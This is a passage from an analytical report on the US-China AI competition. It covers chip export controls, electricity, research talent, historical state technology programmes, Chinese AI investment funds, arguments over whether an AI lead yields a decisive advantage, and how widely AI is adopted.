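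The growth rates used earlier to illustrate the capability lag can be used to convert these gaps roughly into time. A 17-fold gap would put China about 17 months behind, a 5-fold gap nearly 10 months and a 3-fold gap between 6 and 7. Measured lags have been shorter than this formula predicts, so the differences between the scenarios are more useful than the totals. Strict enforcement would add about seven months to China's lag by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and about three if it grows fast.

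Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers with opposite views keep gaining and losing influence in the White House. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops chip smuggling and unregulated renting. A Chinese company has little reason to accept an American cloud provider's terms if it can get the same chips without those terms.

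### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, argue that the United States has a short time to use its lead in computing power before AI can build its own successors. They also say America can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues against tighter controls, saying that they push China to make its own chips and that America would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

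There is strong evidence that export controls are slowing China now. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters for each piece of text, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked computing power. Chinese buyers also pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, which is further evidence that they cannot get enough at home.

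The controls also appear to have encouraged self-reliance. Sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment grew an average of 36 percent a year in the seven quarters after mid-2024, according to Rhodium Group, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank 3 percent a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concludes that the controls gained time but also produced a parallel industry outside Western influence. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* agrees that they sped up Chinese investment and workarounds.

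The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language model projects to modify them. Around major American policy decisions, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The timing is consistent with the controls causing these changes, but Chinese developers had other reasons to want cheap, open models, and the paper reports an association, not a proven cause.

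One weakness in Huang's argument is that China wants its own chips with or without American controls. It set up its national chip fund eight years before the first broad controls. When Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, and the next year Beijing held up imports of the H200. Allowing more chip sales to China will not keep it dependent on American chips if its government refuses to let companies buy them.

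Whether the controls backfire depends on whether strict enforcement causes Chinese production to take off. Rhodium Group projects the same gap in 2030, 5 times, under the transactional policy with slow Chinese production and under strict enforcement with fast production. If enforcement causes the faster production, the United States gains nothing by 2030, though it has a wider lead in 2027. If production would take off anyway, enforcement still leaves the gap at 5 times instead of 3.

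On present evidence, extra pressure alone is unlikely to make China's chipmakers grow quickly. They already have strong government support and a home market short of chips, but they lack machines and experience. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which could worsen the machine shortage by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced machines already in Chinese factories. Without servicing, those machines would wear out over time, but China could retaliate by cutting off mineral supplies. Export controls are also difficult to enforce. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that officials can't track AI chips at scale, and that controls cost American companies sales abroad.

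### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity. Official figures show it added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the US added 53 gigawatts from large power plants, according to the Energy Information Administration. These figures exaggerate the gap because most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which run only part of the time, and the American figure leaves out rooftop panels. But Rhodium Group estimates that China has recently added roughly 100 gigawatts a year of coal power alone, and most of those plants run less than half the time.

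Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could spare enough affordable electricity for 280 gigawatts of AI data centers, more than twice as much as the United States. If Huawei's systems still need 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, those data centers would provide only as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match American computing power in 2030, if China could make enough chips to use the electricity.

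In the United States, a data center can go up in a year or two, but getting power to it often takes longer. A company that wants to connect a power plant or a very large customer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra power. If they can't, the applicant usually has to pay for upgrades and wait for them. Many applicants drop out, and the operator may then have to redo its studies for the others in the queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks these queues, found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from application to operation.

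More money does not necessarily get a data center power sooner. A company can build its own gas-fired plant beside the data center, but manufacturers of gas turbines and transformers have long order backlogs, and local permits take time. Rhodium Group expects these delays to limit how much supply can be added through 2030 beyond what companies have already planned. Spending may help more in the 2030s, when today's investments in advanced nuclear, geothermal and long-duration energy storage could start to produce results. Until then, part of any increase in American AI spending is likely to raise turbine prices or buy chips that sit unused until there is electricity to run them.

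### People

Researchers move between countries more easily than factories do, so the country that trains them does not always employ them. MacroPolo, an American research group, traced the careers of researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, who make up roughly the top fifth of the field.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
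| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022 the United States employed more than twice as many of these researchers as it had educated as undergraduates, and many of those educated elsewhere came from China. But the US share of the workforce was already falling as more Chinese graduates stayed at home. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. DeepSeek shows that a Chinese lab can now recruit a strong team locally. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek staff they traced had never left China to study or work.

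High pay can move an experienced researcher to another lab within weeks. But it adds nobody to the field in the short run, because a student who starts a first degree now will need most of a decade to finish a doctorate. A government can gain researchers faster by admitting them from abroad, which costs little but depends on visas and whether people feel welcome.

China's chip shortage also affects its supply of skilled people. Liang told investors that a lab with little computing power runs fewer experiments, so its researchers get less practice, and the best ones tend to leave for labs where they can test their ideas. American chip controls may therefore hold back Chinese expertise as well as Chinese models.

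## Have governments won technology races by spending before?

Governments have often tried to get ahead in technology by spending more. People who want a larger AI budget usually cite two successes, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Japan's attempt to lead the world in AI, which began in 1982, is less famous but closer to today's situation. The project failed. The United States and Britain had responded with programmes of their own, and the American one alone cost more than twice as much as Japan's.

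### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a computer that could reason from stored knowledge. It called this the fifth generation, after four generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the researchers. The goal was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, each a step of reasoning from known facts to a new one. MITI planned ten years of work and later added an eleventh. The project cost about 54 billion yen, or $417 million according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

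The public expected a machine that could think, talk and obey spoken commands. By 1989 the project's leaders admitted that they had not made the AI advances they had hoped for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). Their largest machine then had 64 processors. They later built one with 512, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor managed about 200,000 inferences a second, so 512 running at full speed would have managed roughly 100 million a second, the bottom of the target range. The engineers therefore came close to their hardware goal, but the machine did not do what people had expected.

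It also did not suit the computer industry. The researchers had based their work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Much of the resulting software needed the project's special machines, while companies were buying other kinds of computer. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. MITI then paid for two more years of work, partly to make the software run on ordinary computers.

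In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol, blamed the way MITI organised the work. MITI had fixed the phases, milestones and hardware in advance, as if for an industrial product, which made it hard to change direction when the research or the market changed. Warren still thought the project had greatly advanced research on logic programming.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that critics judged the project by the wrong standard, because it was meant as basic research for the whole world rather than help for Japanese industry. Furukawa's account partly supports this argument, describing officials who wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to contributing to science. But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged in 1992 that critics faulted it for missing its "grand goals", which were technical as well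 as commercial.

### The American and British answers

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme to build intelligent machines. It spent $1 billion on the programme over ten years, on top of its usual computer research, as Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but later stopped funding it, so they had no need to flatter the agency.

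Japan was one of several reasons for the programme. DARPA's researchers already believed that chips, computer designs and AI were ready for a major advance, and President Reagan wanted to spend more on defence. But many members of Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union, and computer scientists used that alarm to get more funding.

DARPA promised the armed forces three products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help commanders manage a battle. All of them depended on *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA hoped for a general expert system that could be adapted to any task, but its researchers never built one, so they had to write a new program for each job. The navy got two useful planning programs, but DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

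Poor management made things worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, and none lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also disrupted the work, and DARPA left computer networks out of the programme for years. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no money.

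The programme did produce useful technology. Its speech recognition research met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and logistics software called DART reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. DARPA also helped show that computers with very many processors could work, although they were hard to program. Thinking Machines, the company that benefited most visibly, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

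The United States increased its lead over Japan in AI and software during these years. Roland and Shiman partly credit the programme, along with chipmakers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry. But some of the programme's supporters accept that Japan had chosen the wrong approach before America responded. If they are right, America would probably have stayed ahead without the extra billion dollars.

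Britain's answer was the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and brought companies and universities together to work on AI, software and chips. The government paid £200 million of its £350 million budget, according to Hansard (1985), the record of debates in Parliament, and industry was to pay the rest. Georghiou (2018), who helped write the official evaluation, looks back on it in *To every thing there is a season*. The evaluators found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims, yet leading British participants such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground.

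Georghiou attributes this mainly to what the government left out. Margaret Thatcher's government did not want to pay for anything close to a finished product, so Alvey funded only early research. It also did little to train more people, involve users or find investors willing to wait for returns. Rules also got in the way, and one project stalled because its contract required British hardware that was far worse than the American alternative. Some benefits came later or elsewhere, and one Alvey project helped the electronics company Racal towards the mobile phone service it launched in 1985 as Vodafone.

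Alvey also became a template for research partnerships between companies and universities across Europe. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, this change in how governments organised research was the Japanese project's main effect abroad. Governments that had copied a failing project out of fear gained a useful way to organise research, but not the computer industry they wanted.

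### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme put people on the Moon. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, Stine (2009) compares both projects with the energy research the US government funded after the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme | Cost in 2008 dollars | Length | Share of the US economy in the peak year |
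|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 years | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 years | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 years | 0.1% |

Energy research cost the most in total but is generally considered the least successful. It got less money in a typical year, so a lack of urgency may be part of the reason. Stine puts more weight on two other differences. The threats behind the Manhattan Project and Apollo could each be turned into one concrete goal. America feared a German bomb, so it set out to build its own, and it feared Soviet dominance in space, so it set out to land people on the Moon. The government was also the main customer for both projects, so it could pay whatever a working bomb or rocket cost without worrying about whether anyone else would buy one.

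Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheaper fuel, a wider range of sources and less pollution. The technologies it produced also had to compete in a market. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support fuel projects that private companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

A single goal also allowed the government to tolerate waste. Officials first expected the Manhattan Project to cost $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Nobody knew which bomb fuel could be produced, so the government built plants for both uranium and plutonium. Congressional leaders approved the money without knowing what it was for.

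### Is AI a project of this kind?

Some American officials think so. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific discovery with AI. His order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to the South China Morning Post (2025).

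AI resembles these projects in scale and in its need for huge industrial sites. American AI investment in 2026 is 1.8 percent of the economy, more than four times the peak share of either project. But private companies provide most of it, and they need customers. Their shareholders might stop paying long before a 15-fold overrun, which a government building a bomb could ignore.

AI also has no single goal. China-US Focus contrasts the atomic bomb, a breakthrough on one problem, with AI competition, which extends from basic research to hardware and software. AGI doesn't supply a single goal either, because people disagree about what would count as reaching it. The comparison with the bomb works better for narrow military or intelligence uses of AI, where the government is the buyer and can test whether a system meets its requirements.

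Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. They expect a secret military project to make the public distrust AI and to provoke a race with China that America might lose. Apollo was open and civilian, and it encouraged thousands of students to study science. They want a similar AI programme to pay for education, health care, safety research, data, nuclear power and diplomacy with China, among other things.

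Many of these may be worth funding, but a programme with so many aims would lack what, on Stine's account, made Apollo work. It would be more like American energy research, which has several goals and whose results depend on whether businesses and households want to use the technology. Chessen and Martell also say that both historical projects cost about 0.4 percent of the economy each year, which they put at $100 billion today. Stine gives 0.4 percent only for the peak years, so their figure overstates what the two projects cost in a typical year.

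### China's record in chips and manufacturing

China's own industrial policy gives mixed evidence on whether state money can close a technological gap. One example is the three-phase national chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* acknowledges that American critics of state investment cite the corruption and waste in China's chip funds. The article responds that China has since changed how it manages innovation, but this change does not show that the earlier money was well spent.

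The Big Fund strengthened Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, but the gains are greatest in mature chips, older types that don't require the advanced machines China cannot buy.

Made in China 2025, a plan from 2015, has a better record. It set targets for market share and domestic production in ten industries, including electric vehicles, robots, ships and medical devices. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report to Congress, finds that China has met many of the targets and overcome earlier failures of industrial policy.

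One such failure came under a 2006 science plan. By 2012 a Chinese vice premier was complaining that the country's capacity to innovate was still weak. The government then put less emphasis on large state-run projects and more on helping companies to lead. Under Made in China 2025 it also supported many industries at once, so it could learn from the ones that did well. Skills from one industry also helped others. BYD, for example, now a leading maker of electric cars, began by making mobile phone batteries.

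The commission says the government's policies have also repeatedly led to too many factories and brutal price wars, and that growth in the favoured industries has not made up for weakness in the rest of the economy. The surviving companies are often very competitive abroad, but their success does not show whether they were worth what the state spent on the companies that failed. The commission also argues that Washington needs a plan of its own, so it has a reason to emphasise how well China's policies have worked.

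Most of the ten industries already existed in 2015, and foreign companies had shown which products would sell. China was trying to replace those companies rather than guess what would come next. The commission predicts that the same methods will help China be first in newer fields such as quantum technology. China's record in AI better supports the view that the state can help companies catch up than the view that it can buy them a lead.

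### What happened when Chinese governments invested in AI companies

The most detailed evidence about state money in AI comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which compares China's guidance funds with private venture capital funds.

Tracing the money was difficult because 73 percent of it passed through other funds. The researchers combined two databases of investments with China's company register, then followed each investment through up to four layers of funds until they reached a company that made something. This linked more than 90 percent of the money to specific companies. They counted a company as an AI company if its business description included terms such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". The list also included "big data" and "automation", so some of these companies may do little that most people would call AI.

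AI received 23 percent of the government money and 21 percent of the private money, so officials favoured it only slightly more than private investors did. Government funds invested $184 billion in AI across 9,623 companies, an average of about $19 million each. One share sale by Zhipu in July 2026 raised about 200 times that average, so most of the government investments were far too small to pay for a frontier model.

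In China, private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have a larger share of government funds than of AI companies. Local governments also supply more of the state money there than in richer provinces. Beraja and colleagues think this helps founders who cannot easily move to Beijing or Shanghai, since China restricts where people can settle. But many funds are encouraged or required to invest locally, so the pattern may reflect those rules as much as a search for neglected talent.

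The researchers measured performance by how much software a company produced. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much as those backed by the government. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500 percent, a faster rate than the privately backed ones, and had produced much more than companies with no venture funding. Beraja and colleagues see this as evidence that officials did not simply waste the money or give it to friends.

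The privately backed companies still produced more software in total. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows faster (500 percent) than one that goes from 6 to 30 (400 percent), but adds fewer products (10 rather than 24). Software output is also a poor measure of quality or profit. Some of the growth may have come from choosing promising companies, not from the money itself. Local funds, both private and public, seem to have been good at this. The companies they chose looked no better beforehand than those chosen by funds from elsewhere, but went on to produce more.

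Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also received private money, and the government had invested first in about 71 percent of those. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a company directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. This suggests that private investors treated an official's choice of company as useful information when they had little other information about the company.

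The order of events does not prove that government money attracted private money. Government funds may just invest earlier, and some private investors may have cared more about a company's political connections than its product. Beraja and colleagues accept that such connections could play a role. They also warn that the results may not apply to countries with better-informed investors, and say it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost.

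The study weakens the claim that Chinese officials cannot choose good AI companies. But it compares thousands of startups with one another, and a government could be good at funding startups without putting its country ahead in AI.

### Why some programmes worked

The amount of money does not explain these results. American energy research cost more than Apollo, and Strategic Computing cost more than the Fifth Generation project without producing the intelligent machines DARPA had promised. A clear goal and a government buyer helped the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but Strategic Computing had specific products and a military customer too. Its researchers failed because nobody then knew how to write a general expert system. The Fifth Generation engineers nearly met a precise hardware target, but by then few companies wanted the machine.

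A clear goal therefore seems to help only if engineers can reach it with existing science and the result is still useful when they do. Governments can reduce the risk that the result won't be useful by changing course, as China did after 2012 and MITI largely failed to do, or by copying products that already sell. A country that wants to lead in AI cannot rely on copying, so it has to bet on methods that may turn out to be wrong.

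These lessons are tentative, because six famous programmes (Manhattan, Apollo, American energy research, the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and Alvey) are too few to rule out many theories. If each programme were given a trait or not by coin toss, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all the successes and none of the failures had it, or the reverse. With 20 such traits, the chance that at least one separates the two groups perfectly is about 47 percent. People also choose these examples because they are famous, and they hear less about programmes that quietly worked or failed.

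Nobody can know whether Congress would have funded Strategic Computing without the Fifth Generation project. The strongest lesson from that decade doesn't depend on the answer. A rival's budget and ambitions showed how hard it was trying, but not whether it had chosen a technology that would work. In 1982 Japan's plan looked wise to many experts and frightening to its rivals, but ten years later the Japanese government was giving the software away.

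## Does being first in AI decide which country gains power?

The Manhattan Project gave the United States the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union tested its own. America did not use those years to take control of the world, and the two countries stayed rivals for another four decades. People who think being first in AI would matter more usually point out that AI, unlike a bomb, may be able to design better versions of itself, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. Others think power goes to the countries that use a technology most widely, whoever invented it. So far the evidence fits the second view better, but AI already does enough AI research that it would be rash to rule out the first.

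### The argument for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish the transition before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through the transition at the same time, and none will be able to dominate the others.

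According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: that being first in AI decides which country gains power, that AGI was imminent, and that it would arrive suddenly. The case for rushing depends on all three. If the advantage were fifty years away, or built up slowly enough for everyone to follow, nobody would have a reason to hurry now.

One estimate in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group discussion, was that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of the world's output. A country would need a much smaller jump because it starts with more money. Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment in 2026 at about $581 billion,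 so a 17-fold jump would bring the country to roughly $10 trillion, the same level the team would reach. But this calculation treats competing American companies as a single project.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought that if one company dominated the economy, others would probably seize many of its assets by force. The winner might then be whichever government controlled the company's data centers.

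The reading group also argued about the atomic bomb. One member thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year of its nuclear monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third doubted that any government would take a 50 percent chance of ruling the world if the alternative was its own destruction. A lead in AI would be decisive only if it were large enough for the leader to disable a nuclear-armed rival, and if the leader were willing to do so before the rival caught up.

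### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two countries improve their AI in the same way, but one is six months ahead. In the table, the leader's capability starts at 1. Under steady growth, capability doubles every 12 months. Under accelerating growth, the first doubling also takes 12 months, but each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up research.

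| Month | Leader, steady growth | Follower, steady growth | Leader, accelerating growth | Follower, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 68 | 14 |
| 39 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 432 | 26 |

With steady growth, the leader always has 1.4 times the follower's capability. With accelerating growth, it has 1.5 times as much in month 12 and 16 times as much in month 39, so the leader can do far more with its lead even though the follower stays exactly six months behind. The follower reaches the leader's month-39 capability of 432 in month 45.

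The formula behind the table gives infinite capability in month 41, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth before then. Once the leader slows, the follower can catch up. A six-month lead therefore becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop its rival, or to gain an advantage the rival can't later undo. The follower would also do better than the table shows if it could copy some of the leader's work, as Chinese developers now do.

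Whether growth accelerates depends on what economists call returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the idea with the number of researchers and the efficiency of AI software. If doubling the researchers doubles the efficiency, the returns, *r*, are 1. If it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2. Once AI does the research itself, software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In a simple version of this model, where *r* is the return on all the research done so far, each doubling of efficiency takes

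2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. For *r* = 2 this is 0.71, the figure in the example. For *r* = 1 it is 1, so growth is steady. For *r* = 0.5 it is 2, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They think the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power. But they acknowledge that a fixed supply of chips could prevent this, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Past data cannot easily show how much faster the work would have gone with more researchers and the same chips, because labs added chips and researchers at the same time.

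### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI's share of the work at Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a report on Anthropic's securities filing. Writing code is only part of research, and in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

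The feedback from AI into AI research becomes powerful only when people have very little of the work left to do. If Claude did 26 percent of Anthropic's research work instantly and staff put all their time into the other 74 percent, the company would get through 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research as before. If Claude did 90 percent, the factor would be 10, and at 99 percent it would be 100.

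AI is also getting better at deciding which research to do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. But Epoch AI found in November that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task taken from its work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Both results can be right, because TasteVal tests one part of research closely, while Epoch AI's tasks are nearer to a whole job.

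If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, the ability gap between the best models and their followers should be widening, even if the followers stayed the same number of months behind. Epoch AI's index doesn't show this yet. In 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones on average. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag also meant about 8 points. However, the two figures cover slightly different sets of models, and labs may have stronger unreleased models.

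Rhodium Group describes the labs' current use of AI as an early form of recursive self-improvement. It notes that the next stage may need more computing power, which would make the American advantage in chips more valuable. In its scenarios for 2030, that advantage ranges from 3 to 17 times.

### Ding's case for spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 index compared Chinese and American AI, is now a political scientist at George Washington University. In his 2024 book on technology and the rise of great powers, he argues that being first matters less than most governments think. The book is about *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy. They raise productivity only after companies in many industries learn to use them, which can take decades. In his view, the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary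 engineers to spread the technology fastest.

If a technology takes 30 years to spread, a six-month head start is less than 2 percent of that time, and training more engineers could easily matter more.

Ding's best test case is Japan, whose companies led the world in consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries in the 1980s. If power went to the country with the leading industries, as the usual theory holds, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, partly because American universities trained more people in software, and that this produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

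In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewers discuss Ding's book with him. One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan was simply too small to match the American economy. By his figures, it had about a third as many people as the United States, so it would have needed three times the income per person. China has four times the American population, so it would need only a quarter of the income per person. Kang also blames Japan's long stagnation on economic reforms that its governments failed to make.

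Ding answers that Japan had about half of America's population and was still a real challenger. In the early 1990s, its income per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total economy at 71 percent. But half the population with 85 percent of the income would make an economy only about 43 percent as large, so the two figures probably use different prices. The strong yen of those years may have raised the 71 percent figure a lot. Kang's objection is therefore more serious than Ding allows. Japan had fewer people and also spread computers more slowly, and we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

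Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can spot some early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention them. Few people now doubt that AI has many uses, so the objection matters less for AI than it would for, say, green energy.

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so fast that its spread depends on its ability to copy itself, not on the supply of engineers. If so, the theory might not hold for AI. People had to rewire factories to use electricity, but an AI agent may be able to write the software a company needs, connect it to the old systems and train the staff. AI could then spread in a few years instead of decades, and a one-year lead would be a much larger share of that time.

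Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it has a broader base of software skills. He also thinks Washington worries too much about its best inventions leaking out. If he is right, American money would do more good in ordinary universities and training courses than in a slightly better frontier model. He warns against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

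### Two countries could each lead in something different

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, expects neither country to win outright. He predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the best models and the services built on them, while China leads in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. By his figures, American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have about 10 percent. He thinks Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes a divided outcome more likely, because Chinese companies can use them to spread good enough products.

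Kahl assumes that a lead in one area does not carry over easily to others. That has been true so far, since the United States has the best language models but buys most of its drones from China. Bostrom assumes that a lead in AI would carry over, because a sufficiently capable AI could design better robots, factories and weapons for its owner. But even a brilliant robot design needs motors, magnets and a factory, so American AI companies would still need years, or foreign suppliers, to turn the design into national power.

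### Who uses AI, and whose AI do they use?

Measurements of AI use give different answers depending on what they count.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI, second half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Monthly users of each country's products in the world's top 20, June 2026 (AICPB) | Over 1.4 billion, 8 products | About 1.3 billion, 11 products |
| Share of model downloads on Hugging Face, 2025 | 31% | 41% |
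| Share of the world's AI computing power, April 2025 (Epoch AI) | 75% | 15% |

Microsoft's figures, which Luong cites, show that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States. The figures don't cover use by companies, and Microsoft had weaker data for China. China still had more users, because its population is about four times as large. But the percentages are the better measure for Ding's theory, since productivity depends on how much of an economy uses a technology. The United States was ahead on that measure, even though China's government had made adoption its main goal.

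Adoption by companies is harder to compare. Just over 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers used AI by September 2026, far below the official figure of more than 80 percent for "key industries". In August 2025, the US Census Bureau's business survey found that a little under 10 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services. The threefold difference may overstate China's lead, because the American survey was a year older and included small firms of every kind, such as restaurants and builders. Large manufacturers probably use AI more than the average company in both countries.

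Most visits to AI websites go to American products. Fourteen of the 20 most visited sites are American, and ChatGPT had more than 5.6 billion visits in a month, according to Rhodium Group. China's four sites in the top 20 had about 1 billion between them. American companies also dominate the business software through which many firms first encounter AI. In 2024, 37 American companies each earned more than $1 billion from online business software, and no Chinese company did.

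China's strength is in open models that other people build on. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 1.4 billion times in 2025, compared with 544 million times for Meta's. Some American companies save money by using Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while its use of AI kept growing, partly by sending its engineers' routine work to Zhipu and Moonshot models.

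It is less clear that these downloads give China power. Users can keep or replace a downloaded model whatever Beijing does, so China has little to threaten them with. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to try to turn the models' popularity into sales of Chinese chips, devices and data centers, which are harder to replace. If that fails, foreign companies get cheap Chinese AI without depending on China. China might still gain some influence over technical standards and over the political content of the models' answers, though users can alter an open model.

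### Can factories make up for weaker models?

Luong gives the fullest argument that China could gain power without being first. The argument rests on two feedback loops. In the digital loop, wide use of open models helps developers improve them. In the physical loop, factories and robots use AI and record what happens. Developers use these records to train better models, which can then do harder jobs in the factories.

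Small models connect the two loops. A factory that wants to check parts for defects can use a small open model instead of a frontier model, train it further on pictures from the production line and run it on a cheap chip beside the machines. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier models and can do most of the routine steps in an agent's work. American export controls barely affect these models, because the controls cover the advanced chips that frontier models need.

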